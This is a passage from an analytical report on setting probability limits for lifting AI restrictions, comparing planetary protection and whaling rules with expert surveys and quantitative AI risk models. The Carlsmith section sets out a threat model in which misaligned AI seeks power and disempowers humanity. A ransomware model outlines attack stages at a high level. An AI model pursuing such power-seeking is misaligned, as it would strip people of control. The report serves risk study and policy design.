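Engineers could estimate the chance of a crash from past crashes, and the chance of release from models of the spacecraft. They had little scientific basis for estimating the chance of growth. According to the National Research Council, published estimates varied by up to ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. The count of organisms was also uncertain, because laboratory cultures can miss up to 99% of the microbes in a population.

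After the two Viking landers sent back the first detailed measurements from the surface of Mars in 1976, NASA asked the council for a better estimate. The council's 1978 committee "reluctantly" recommended a value below one in 10 billion for the surface outside the polar regions, because the rules required a number. It chose one in 100 million for the ground beneath that surface and one in 10 million for the polar caps. The committee compared conditions on Mars with the known limits of life, but converting that comparison into a probability was subjective. Scientists disputed the values, and no Mars mission ever flew under them.

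### What COSPAR uses now

In 1984, COSPAR stopped using one in 1,000 as its guiding criterion and adopted five categories based on the destination and type of mission. In 1992, the National Research Council endorsed the change and said that the potential for contaminating Mars was "difficult, if not impossible" to estimate.

A Mars lander may now carry at most 500,000 bacterial spores, with no more than 300,000 on its surfaces. If it will look for life, or land where organisms from Earth might grow, the usual limit for its surfaces is 30 spores. Technicians heat samples from the spacecraft to 80°C for 15 minutes and count what grows over the next three days. To check the limit of 30, they make this count before sterilisation and calculate how many spores remain from the known strength of the treatment, which must reduce the number at least 10,000-fold.

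A spore limit is much easier to check than a probability of contamination, but adopting one did not remove the need to estimate the chance of growth, which was disputed. The council pointed out in 2006 that anyone who combines a spore limit with a tolerable probability of contamination has implicitly assumed a value for that chance. A capability threshold for AI would involve a similar implicit assumption.

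COSPAR still uses probabilities in some places. The default remains one in 1,000 when a mission needs a number and no other rule applies. Missions to icy worlds, such as moons with an ocean under a frozen crust, start in a strict category. A team can move its mission to a lighter category by showing that the probability of any part of the spacecraft reaching a place warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years is below one in 10,000. No known organism from Earth can reproduce below −28°C.

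This rule is the closest in the three regimes to a numerical condition for lifting a restriction. The restriction applies by default, and the requirements are relaxed if the mission team shows that the probability is low enough. The rule is workable because COSPAR replaced a question about biology with one about temperature and the movement of ice. For a European mission to Jupiter's moon Ganymede, scientists calculated that material from a crash would take at least 7,000 years to reach warm enough ice. COSPAR expects that missions to Europa and Enceladus could hardly ever pass the same test, because water may lie close to the surface there.

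The precedent is limited because a mistake would probably spoil a search for life rather than kill anyone, and because the space agencies that must follow the policy also want to protect that search. AI developers and governments would have stronger reasons to dispute an unfavourable estimate.

For material brought back to Earth, where a mistake could be worse, planners have commonly used a limit of one in a million on the chance that a single unsterilised particle escapes. In 2011, the European Space Agency commissioned a study of how much assurance a Mars mission needs, and 12 experts carried it out for the European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012). COSPAR's current rules for returned samples contain no such probability. They require containment for samples from Mars and prohibit a destructive impact on return. If the containment may have failed and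 nobody can sterilise the sample, the spacecraft must not return to Earth.

COSPAR asks six questions about samples from asteroids, comets and icy worlds, such as whether most of the evidence indicates that the body they came from never had liquid water. If the answer to any question is "yes", the samples don't need containment, and "uncertain" counts as "no". An AI agreement could also count "uncertain" as "no" without adopting a probability limit.

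### Whaling: a tested formula and a moratorium that stayed

Members of the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits to zero, and promised to review the effects by 1990 and consider other limits. Supporters of the moratorium cited uncertainty about how many whales could safely be caught. The Commission's Scientific Committee had not advised that a moratorium was necessary, according to *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* (Goodman, 2017). Goodman is not a neutral observer, because he works for Japan's whaling research institute and has been on the country's delegation since 1998.

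If uncertainty was the reason for the moratorium, a catch rule that allowed for uncertainty could be the reason to lift it. The committee spent eight years developing one, the Revised Management Procedure. Its central formula needs only the record of past catches and estimates of the number of whales from surveys, with their margins of error. A computer program then proceeds as follows:

1. It tries many combinations of how productive the stock is and how far whaling has reduced it, and gives more weight to those that fit the data.
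2. It calculates a catch for each combination. If the stock is at or below 54% of its size before whaling, the catch is zero. Above that threshold, the catch is 3 × productivity × (current share of original size − 0.54) × number of whales.
3. It ranks the results and picks one slightly below the middle, at the 41st percentile.

For an invented stock of 10,000 whales at 74% of its original size, with a productivity of 2%, the formula gives 3 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 10,000, or 120 whales a year. If the same number of whales were 64% of the original stock, the catch would be 60. Each of these results is for a single combination of values. If the surveys are so poor that half of the weight is on combinations with a zero catch, the limit is zero, even if the best estimate of the stock is above the threshold. Whalers therefore have a reason to pay for better surveys.

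The scientists tested the procedure on simulated whale populations over 100 years. They included false catch records, biased surveys and a changing environment, and checked whether the stocks survived. They could therefore agree on a rule without first agreeing on the true number of whales. AI researchers could test a rule for lifting restrictions this way only if they had simulations of AI catastrophes that they trusted. Those simulations would rest on much weaker knowledge than population models of whales do.

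The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted that the procedure completed "the main scientific component" of a new system for managing whaling. But it barred use of the procedure until the rest of the system was in place, and confirmed that the moratorium still applied. The International Whaling Commission (1998) recorded that the zero limits of 1982 were still unchanged.

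### Why scientific agreement was not enough

The members wanted more than a formula because they had recently learned that the Soviet Union had greatly under-reported its catches, including blue, humpback and right whales. A catch limit is of little use if nobody knows how many whales the ships take, and false records distort the next calculation. The 1994 resolution therefore called for an effective system of inspection and observation. A later resolution by the International Whaling Commission added that the calculated limit must cover all deaths caused by people, including those from fishing nets and ship collisions.

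The members never agreed on the remaining parts, and negotiations broke down in 2006. Some governments oppose commercial whaling however many whales there are, so no stock estimate could change their position. Changing catch limits takes three quarters of the votes, whether to introduce the moratorium or to end it, so these governments can block its removal. Goodman blames "deep philosophical and political divisions" for the deadlock. He leaves out that the demand for inspections was reasonable, but even perfect inspections would not have persuaded a government that objects to killing any whales.

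Governments that want to hunt whales use the formula on their own. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Its Fisheries Agency calculates catch limits with the Commission's procedure, but at a "tuning level" of 0.6 instead of the 0.72 the Commission had chosen. The tuning level is the fraction of its original size that a stock typically has after 100 years in a standard simulation, so a lower level permits larger catches. Japan can therefore cite the Commission's method while using a smaller safety margin than the Commission's members agreed on.

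The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Report of a Panel Appointed to Review Research and Recommendations* (2024) accepted yearly limits of 56 sei whales and 154 Bryde's whales as consistent with the procedure, but noted that the calculations assume whales mix freely across an area larger than the waters where Japan takes all of its catch. If the whales do not mix, the local stock could lose far more than the formula is meant to allow.

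The International Whaling Commission has made scientific advice decisive for hunting by Indigenous communities. Under its *Amendments To The Schedule*, which members adopted in 2018, these communities' catch limits continue for another six years if the Scientific Committee advises that the limits will not harm the stock and certain other conditions are met. The Commission first used this procedure at its 2024 meeting in Lima, according to ECO Magazine's *Progress Made on Scientific Measures at the International Whaling Commission Meeting*. By then, members had already accepted that these communities may hunt and had written into the rules what would follow from a favourable finding.

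An AI agreement could likewise state in advance that a restriction ends when an agreed body finds that the risk is below the limit. A government that opposes advanced AI for other reasons, such as unemployment, could then no longer use its vote to keep the restriction in place, but it would have a strong reason to fight over who sits on that body and the assumptions behind its risk estimate.

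## Expert judgement of the probability of AI catastrophe

A body that had to estimate the risk under an AI agreement would currently rely mostly on expert elicitation, a structured way to obtain probabilities from people's judgement, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Thousands of AI researchers and several panels of forecasters have given probabilities. Typical answers for this century range from about 0.1% to 20%, depending on who answers and how the question defines a catastrophe.

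### The surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It kept almost all its questions the same through the third round, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so readers can compare the answers over time. The fourth round came out in September 2026, although the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake.

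Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

The doubled median probably exaggerates the change. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if another 2% of respondents had written 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped to the next common answer below 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 gave at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. The share has probably risen since then but has not doubled.

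Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, the median was 5% for a question about AI advances in general but 10% for one about humans' inability to control AI, although the second outcome is only one part of the first. The 2024 respondents expected a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

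Because the response rate was low, the true share could be far from 51%. It would be about 5% if nobody who ignored the invitation would have given 10% or more, and about 95% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey data alone cannot exclude them. AI Impacts thinks people at frontier AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the six venues.

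### Superforecasters and specialists

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on risks to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or other dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting competitions. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* explains that they estimated the chance of human extinction, which included any fall in the population below 5,000, and the chance of a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

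Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives median probabilities of extinction caused by AI by 2100 of 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. The two groups debated the question but hardly changed their estimates. Individual answers differed far more than the medians, with the middle 90% ranging from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero.

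The institute now runs a regular panel, LEAP, that surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them about an AI catastrophe of the same size. *Bloomberg*, insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians, shown here beside the tournament's.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
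| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 fell by more than half, but the institute used a different panel, so the drop does not show that anyone became less worried. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 was ten times higher than in 2022, even though only about half as much time remained.

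*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) studied 22 people to find out why the camps disagree. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best questions would, on average, narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by about one. The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%.

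Finke's plan would give the parties five years to settle the conditions for lifting the restrictions. If Rosenberg and colleagues' participants are typical, a council drawn from both camps would still be divided after five years.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Headlines often put these percentages side by side, but they refer to different events.

| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median or reported estimate |
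|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% (specialists), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| LEAP, 2026 | Death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 5% (experts), 2.4% (superforecasters) |
| LEAP, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) |
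| Over 270 experts, MIT AI Risk Initiative | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | 10% |

The outcomes covered by the first and third rows only partly overlap. If AI systems took permanent control but left everyone alive, that would count under the researchers' definition but not LEAP's. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would count under LEAP's definition, but not the researchers' if civilisation recovered. The estimate in the last row, from NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, also assumes that nobody introduces further safeguards.

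That assumption matters for a treaty. Most respondents have to guess what governments and companies will do about the danger. Someone who expects strict regulation may answer 2% but believe the risk would be 30% without it. The parties to an agreement need to know what the risk would be if they lifted the restrictions, and an estimate that already assumes success in managing AI could mislead them badly.

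LEAP comes nearer to this because its experts also gave estimates under different rates of AI progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by then, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The difference is weak evidence for the benefit of slowing AI down, because progress might be slow when the technology is harder than expected, and the risk in that case may not match the risk when powerful AI is feasible and only a treaty holds it back.

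According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report to correct an error. The report had presented answers to a question about how panellists would later judge AI progress as if they were forecasts of the progress itself.

People who work on AI have also given estimates. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going very badly, which need not mean extinction, at 25%. Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence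 Could Kill Humans*. These stated beliefs show that some people close to the technology are worried, but the speakers weren't chosen as a sample and didn't all answer the same question.

The answer format can greatly affect estimates. In an experiment with members of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked some people for the probability of extinction as a percentage. Others saw examples of rare events and then gave odds in the form "one in so many". The second group's median was several orders of magnitude lower. On a percentage scale, 1% looks like the smallest reasonable answer, yet it is 10,000 times as high as one in a million. Many people probably have no settled belief that favours one over the other. Specialists have thought about the question for longer, but the experiment is a good reason to test the format on them too before a treaty depends on their answers.

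### Multiplying Carlsmith's steps

In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke his estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe into six steps to make it easier to inspect. Powerful AI must become feasible by 2070, and people must have strong incentives to build it. Systems that pursue the intended goals must be much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive. The flawed systems must then seek power in high-stakes situations, gain enough of it to disempower humanity, and thereby cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them to get about 5%. He later raised his estimate to about 10%.

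*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, contains a survey based on a modified version of these steps. The survey assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work) is invented, and it separates accidents from deliberate misuse. The 42 respondents came from online communities interested in AI risk, and 14 described themselves as at least marginal experts.

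| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but flawed ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI reaches situations in which it can do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
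| The damage grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The experts' answers are within seven percentage points of the overall average on all but one step, yet the product of their answers is more than 1.5 times the product of the overall averages. Most of the difference comes from the fifth step. If the experts had answered 57.0% on that step, their product would have been 22%.

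Small differences at every step matter just as much. If all six steps have the same probability, the product is about 5% at 61% each, about 10% at 68%, 26% at 80% and 53% at 90%. Raising each step from 61% to 68% is therefore enough to go from Carlsmith's first estimate to his second, and few people could say with confidence whether 61% or 68% is right for a step.

The respondents also estimated the total risk directly. Their average was 23.2%, and the experts' was 39.1%. Both were higher than the product of the step probabilities. Perhaps they had in mind routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out. People may also give later steps too low a probability, because it is hard to imagine that five unlikely things have already happened and then judge the sixth on that basis.

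*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* instead attributes high estimates to people ignoring how uncertain each step is. In an invented example, each of six steps has a probability of either 90% or 10%, both equally likely. The average for each step is 50%, and the product of the averages is 1.6%. But the true product is below 1% in 57 of the 64 possible combinations, because two low steps are enough to bring it that low. In one combination, all six are high and the risk is 53%. From the survey data, the essay's best estimate is 1.6%, and it concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

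This point is useful for directing research, since finding out whether even one step is unlikely would greatly change the total. It is a weaker argument for relaxing a restriction, because the NRC compares average risk with its safety goals, and the average in the example stays at 1.6% whatever the spread, as long as the steps are independent. They may not be. If controlling AI is harder than expected, several steps probably become more likely together, which raises the average.

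### The case against using these probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They looked for an adequate justification for such estimates and found none.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of similar drivers, but AI catastrophe has no such reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to supply a frequency. One could count species that displaced others, or dangerous inventions that people survived, but the estimate would depend on which set one chose. Nobody can derive the risk from a tested theory either, the way astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Although a six-step model is structured like a derivation, its inputs are still opinions.

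That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which we might trust if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions. For rare events, such a record is nearly impossible to build. Suppose one person gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% probability and another gives them 0.1%. Even if the first person is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second person will look slightly better. It would take about 300 such questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one event, and if that event were human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecast.

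Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now at the AI Now Institute, a research group, made a similar objection in September 2026 in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She insists that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. No single outcome can disprove a forecast of 10%, but meteorologists make thousands of forecasts and can check how often it rains when they say 10%.

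*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking them for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. It also points out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The paper's own survey, from the summer of 2024, had 4,260 usable responses. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, and 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

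These results are more compatible with those of AI Impacts than they seem. A researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. The 3% also leaves out the 4% who named alignment and control and the 1% who named disempowerment, and AI Impacts asks about both. O'Donovan and colleagues had a similar problem with participation, since their response rate was 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. But they are right that a government cannot learn from a median of 10% why researchers chose it or how firmly they believe it.

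### Why governments might use them anyway

A common reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Suppose a year's pause in AI development costs 1% of the world's yearly income, and a government considers an AI catastrophe as bad as losing 100 years of income. Refusing the pause then makes sense only if the pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by less than one in 10,000.

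This shows that governments cannot avoid estimating the probability of AI catastrophe, but it does not make anyone's estimate accurate. A rough estimate is enough for many policies. Better security at AI laboratories, for example, is worth having whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%. A numerical condition for lifting restrictions would require a much more precise estimate.

Some forecasts can be scored, which could help forecasters earn trust. In LEAP, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because the models had already been released, which shows that questions need precisely defined outcomes. Scores on short-range forecasts would help identify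 careless forecasters but would do less to settle the main dispute, because Rosenberg and colleagues' participants expected to learn little by 2030.

The most persuasive reply comes from Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys. In the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, she calls the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" more informative than the exact percentage. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the concerned group's 20% is about one in 340 a year, and the sceptics' 0.12% is about one in 63,000. Both are well above the one in a million a year that British regulators consider broadly acceptable for an individual. If a treaty used that figure as its limit, the two groups could agree today that the limit had not been met.

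The sceptics and the concerned group would find it much harder to agree that the condition had been met than that it had not. The sceptics' estimate would have to fall 16-fold and the concerned group's about 3,000-fold. Some individuals gave estimates far below those of both groups, including the tournament participants who answered one in a million for the whole century, or zero. They would have considered the condition met from the start.

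### What the missed forecasts of AI progress show

Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. When participants in the 2022 tournament predicted specific advances in AI, superforecasters gave the outcomes that later occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its newer panel is substantially underestimating progress. In 2016, AI researchers expected an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061, but in the latest survey that date was 2042.

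This is a good reason to give superforecasters less authority on AI than their record on other subjects would suggest. It doesn't show that the specialists are right about extinction. Their forecasts of AI capabilities were less wrong than the superforecasters', but the risk also depends on what happens once AI has those capabilities, and nobody has scored their forecasts of that. Specialists may also have chosen their field because they already thought AI was dangerous.

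When the institute asked LEAP panellists to assume rapid progress, both groups' estimates roughly doubled, insider.gr reports. For 2100, that means about 10% for the experts and 5% for the superforecasters. If forecasters' only mistake is that they have underestimated the speed of progress, their estimates are, by their own reasoning, too low by a factor of about two. That is small compared with the disagreement between the concerned and sceptical groups.

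A twofold difference in the estimated risk could still decide whether a treaty's limit is met. In the latest panel, the median expert expected AGI by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A few surprising benchmark results could make that forecast earlier and raise the council's estimate of the risk, even if no AI system had become less safe. Parties that had just relaxed their restrictions might then have to restore them.

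## AI risk models built from scenarios and measurements

Since 2025, several groups have tried to estimate AI risks the way reactor analysts do. They describe step by step how a particular harm would happen, as Carlsmith did, but where possible they base their numbers on records and test results as well as judgement.

### From test scores to harm

Most published measurements of AI risk actually measure capability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and cannot replace it. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a research organisation. They divide risk modelling into two linked tasks: tracing the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely and severe that harm is.

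They also compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine calculated probabilities with firm requirements, such as the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. AI developers would struggle to meet such a requirement because they do not design a model's internal logic. Training adjusts billions of numbers to fit data, so nobody has a blueprint from which to prove that the finished system will never behave in a particular way.

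Touzet and colleagues suggest, as one option, that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. The parties to an AI agreement could use the same procedure to decide whether to lift a restriction, but they would have to set the limits themselves, because Touzet and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sets out a more general procedure. Assessors sample the space of possible hazards to decide which to examine, follow causal chains forwards and backwards to quantify the risks, and document their uncertainty and reasoning in a workbook. If two governments used the same workbook, they could at least see where their estimates diverge. The procedure does not supply the missing data, so assessors still have to fill most of the gaps with their own judgement.

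### A ransomware model worked through

SaferAI's most detailed application of its method is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The paper breaks attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

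One model covers gangs of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies, copy their data, lock the originals and demand a ransom. The table shows the most likely value for each input and, where available, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Input | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) |
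| Chance of entering the network | 60% (25 to 90%) | 66% (18 to 93%) |
| Chance of running their own software | 50% (20 to 90%) | 61% (10 to 92%) |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% (25 to 90%) | 76% (18 to 95%) |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 65% (50 to 80%) | 70% (45 to 86%) |
| Chance of locking the data | 80% (60 to 90%) | 82% (69 to 93%) |
| Chance that four easier steps all succeed | 59% | 61% |
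| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 ($300,000 to $1.5 million) | $703,000 ($279,000 to $1.8 million) |

An attack succeeds only if every step does. Without AI, the step probabilities multiply to 6.4%, so ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year succeed 128 times in total. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who do pay about $550,000, which adds an average of $165,000 per victim to the recovery cost. This brings the damage per successful attack to roughly $0.8 million and the total to about $102 million a year.

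The input ranges are so wide that the yearly loss would be about $29,000 with every input at its low end and about $16 billion with every input at its high end. Both results are extremely unlikely if the errors are unrelated, so Murray and colleagues used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. With the AI of October 2025, 90% of the simulated losses were between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a 200-fold range. For an AI system able to solve every task in the two hacking benchmarks they used, the 90% range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

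The figure of $102 million without AI comes from multiplying the inputs. Multiplying the most likely inputs with the AI of October 2025 in the same way gives about $260 million. The most common result with that AI was $103 million, but comparing this with the $102 million makes it look as if AI had no effect, because the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution. An AI agreement would therefore have to specify which summary figure counts, as the NRC did when it chose the mean.

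Some of the baseline inputs are also weakly supported. Murray and colleagues had three estimates of how many attacks a gang makes a year: 150 based on available working hours, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income a gang would need to stay motivated. They chose 200. The estimate of 350 assumes three or four successes per person a year, or about 35 for a gang of ten, but the finished model gives each gang only 13 successes a year.

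The ransomware model's result can at least be compared with known totals. Scaling the gangs' ransom income up to all ransomware criminals gives about $600 million a year, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. No such check is possible for a model of an AI catastrophe.

The model assumes that criminals can get around an AI system's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. Both assumptions raise the estimated losses. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

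### Who supplies the estimates

The "with AI" estimates in the table come from an AI model. Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine accepted. For the ransomware model alone, each expert had to make 50 estimates, give a range and reasons for each, discuss them with the others and then revise them. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of skills.

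For the other eight models, the team asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. They tested this approach on the ransomware model, for which human experts had also given estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimate.

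The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though they had been told it could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts made mistakes too. One expert's estimate of a quantity with AI was a third of the baseline value without AI, which the expert had apparently ignored. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found it promising that simulated experts' estimates can correlate strongly with those of human experts. Strong correlation may be enough for ranking risks. But estimates can correlate perfectly and still all be ten times too low, which would be a serious problem for a lift condition with a fixed limit. A treaty body would also have reason for caution because a company's AI model would supply estimates used to decide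 whether that company may build a more powerful one.

### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute applied a simpler version of the method to biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) The median expert estimate was 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI systems acquired certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 0.3% gives a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic, and a yearly risk of 1.5% gives a 14% chance.

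The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the question was about 2028 and that participants also estimated the effect of safeguards. If companies protected their models against misuse and suppliers had to screen orders for synthetic genetic material, the median expert's estimate fell back to about 0.4%. The same AI capability could therefore come with a yearly risk of 0.4% or 1.5%, depending partly on rules for companies that do not develop AI. A condition for lifting restrictions based on capability alone would treat the two situations as equal.

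*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert estimates and covers only attacks by individuals acting alone. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The expected deaths depend on both this average and the probability, and the average is at least as uncertain as the probability.

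In 2025, a group called Active Site measured one of the steps in a randomised trial of how much access to AI models improved people's laboratory skills. The institute collected forecasts of the outcome. According to its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most of the people who had made forecasts slightly lowered their estimates of the epidemic risk in 2028.

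They also said they would expect the risk of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful. The NRC has a similar conversion factor for core damage, but this one comes from judgement.

The participants' estimates moved much closer together after they saw the trial results and one another's forecasts. The specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament hardly changed their minds after debating, but they had no comparable measurement to discuss. Trials of this kind are probably the most promising way to narrow disputes about an individual step, although people can converge simply because they have seen what others think, and agreement doesn't prove that their estimates are accurate.

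### Harms that nobody has listed

Even a perfect risk estimate covers only the scenario it describes. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this the central weakness of AI risk analysis. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on past events will estimate the risk from the last two groups at zero.

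These risk models start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss is the sum of the losses from randomly occurring events. If a type of event happens once in 50 years and costs $10 billion on average, the expected loss is $200 million a year. To estimate the frequency or the average loss, analysts have to know what the event is. With a new drug, they may not know how often it damages the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how to count it. They lack this knowledge for many possible harms from AI.

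Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance specialists estimate each scenario's probability and cost. The groups would work independently and repeat the process regularly. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack, with details as specific as the street corner and wind direction.

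Regular exercises of this kind would identify some catastrophes that nobody had imagined before. They could also make people less pessimistic, since some frightening scenarios look implausible once somebody has to spell out each step. But Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty would remain, because nobody can tell how much of the risk comes from catastrophes that are still unimagined.

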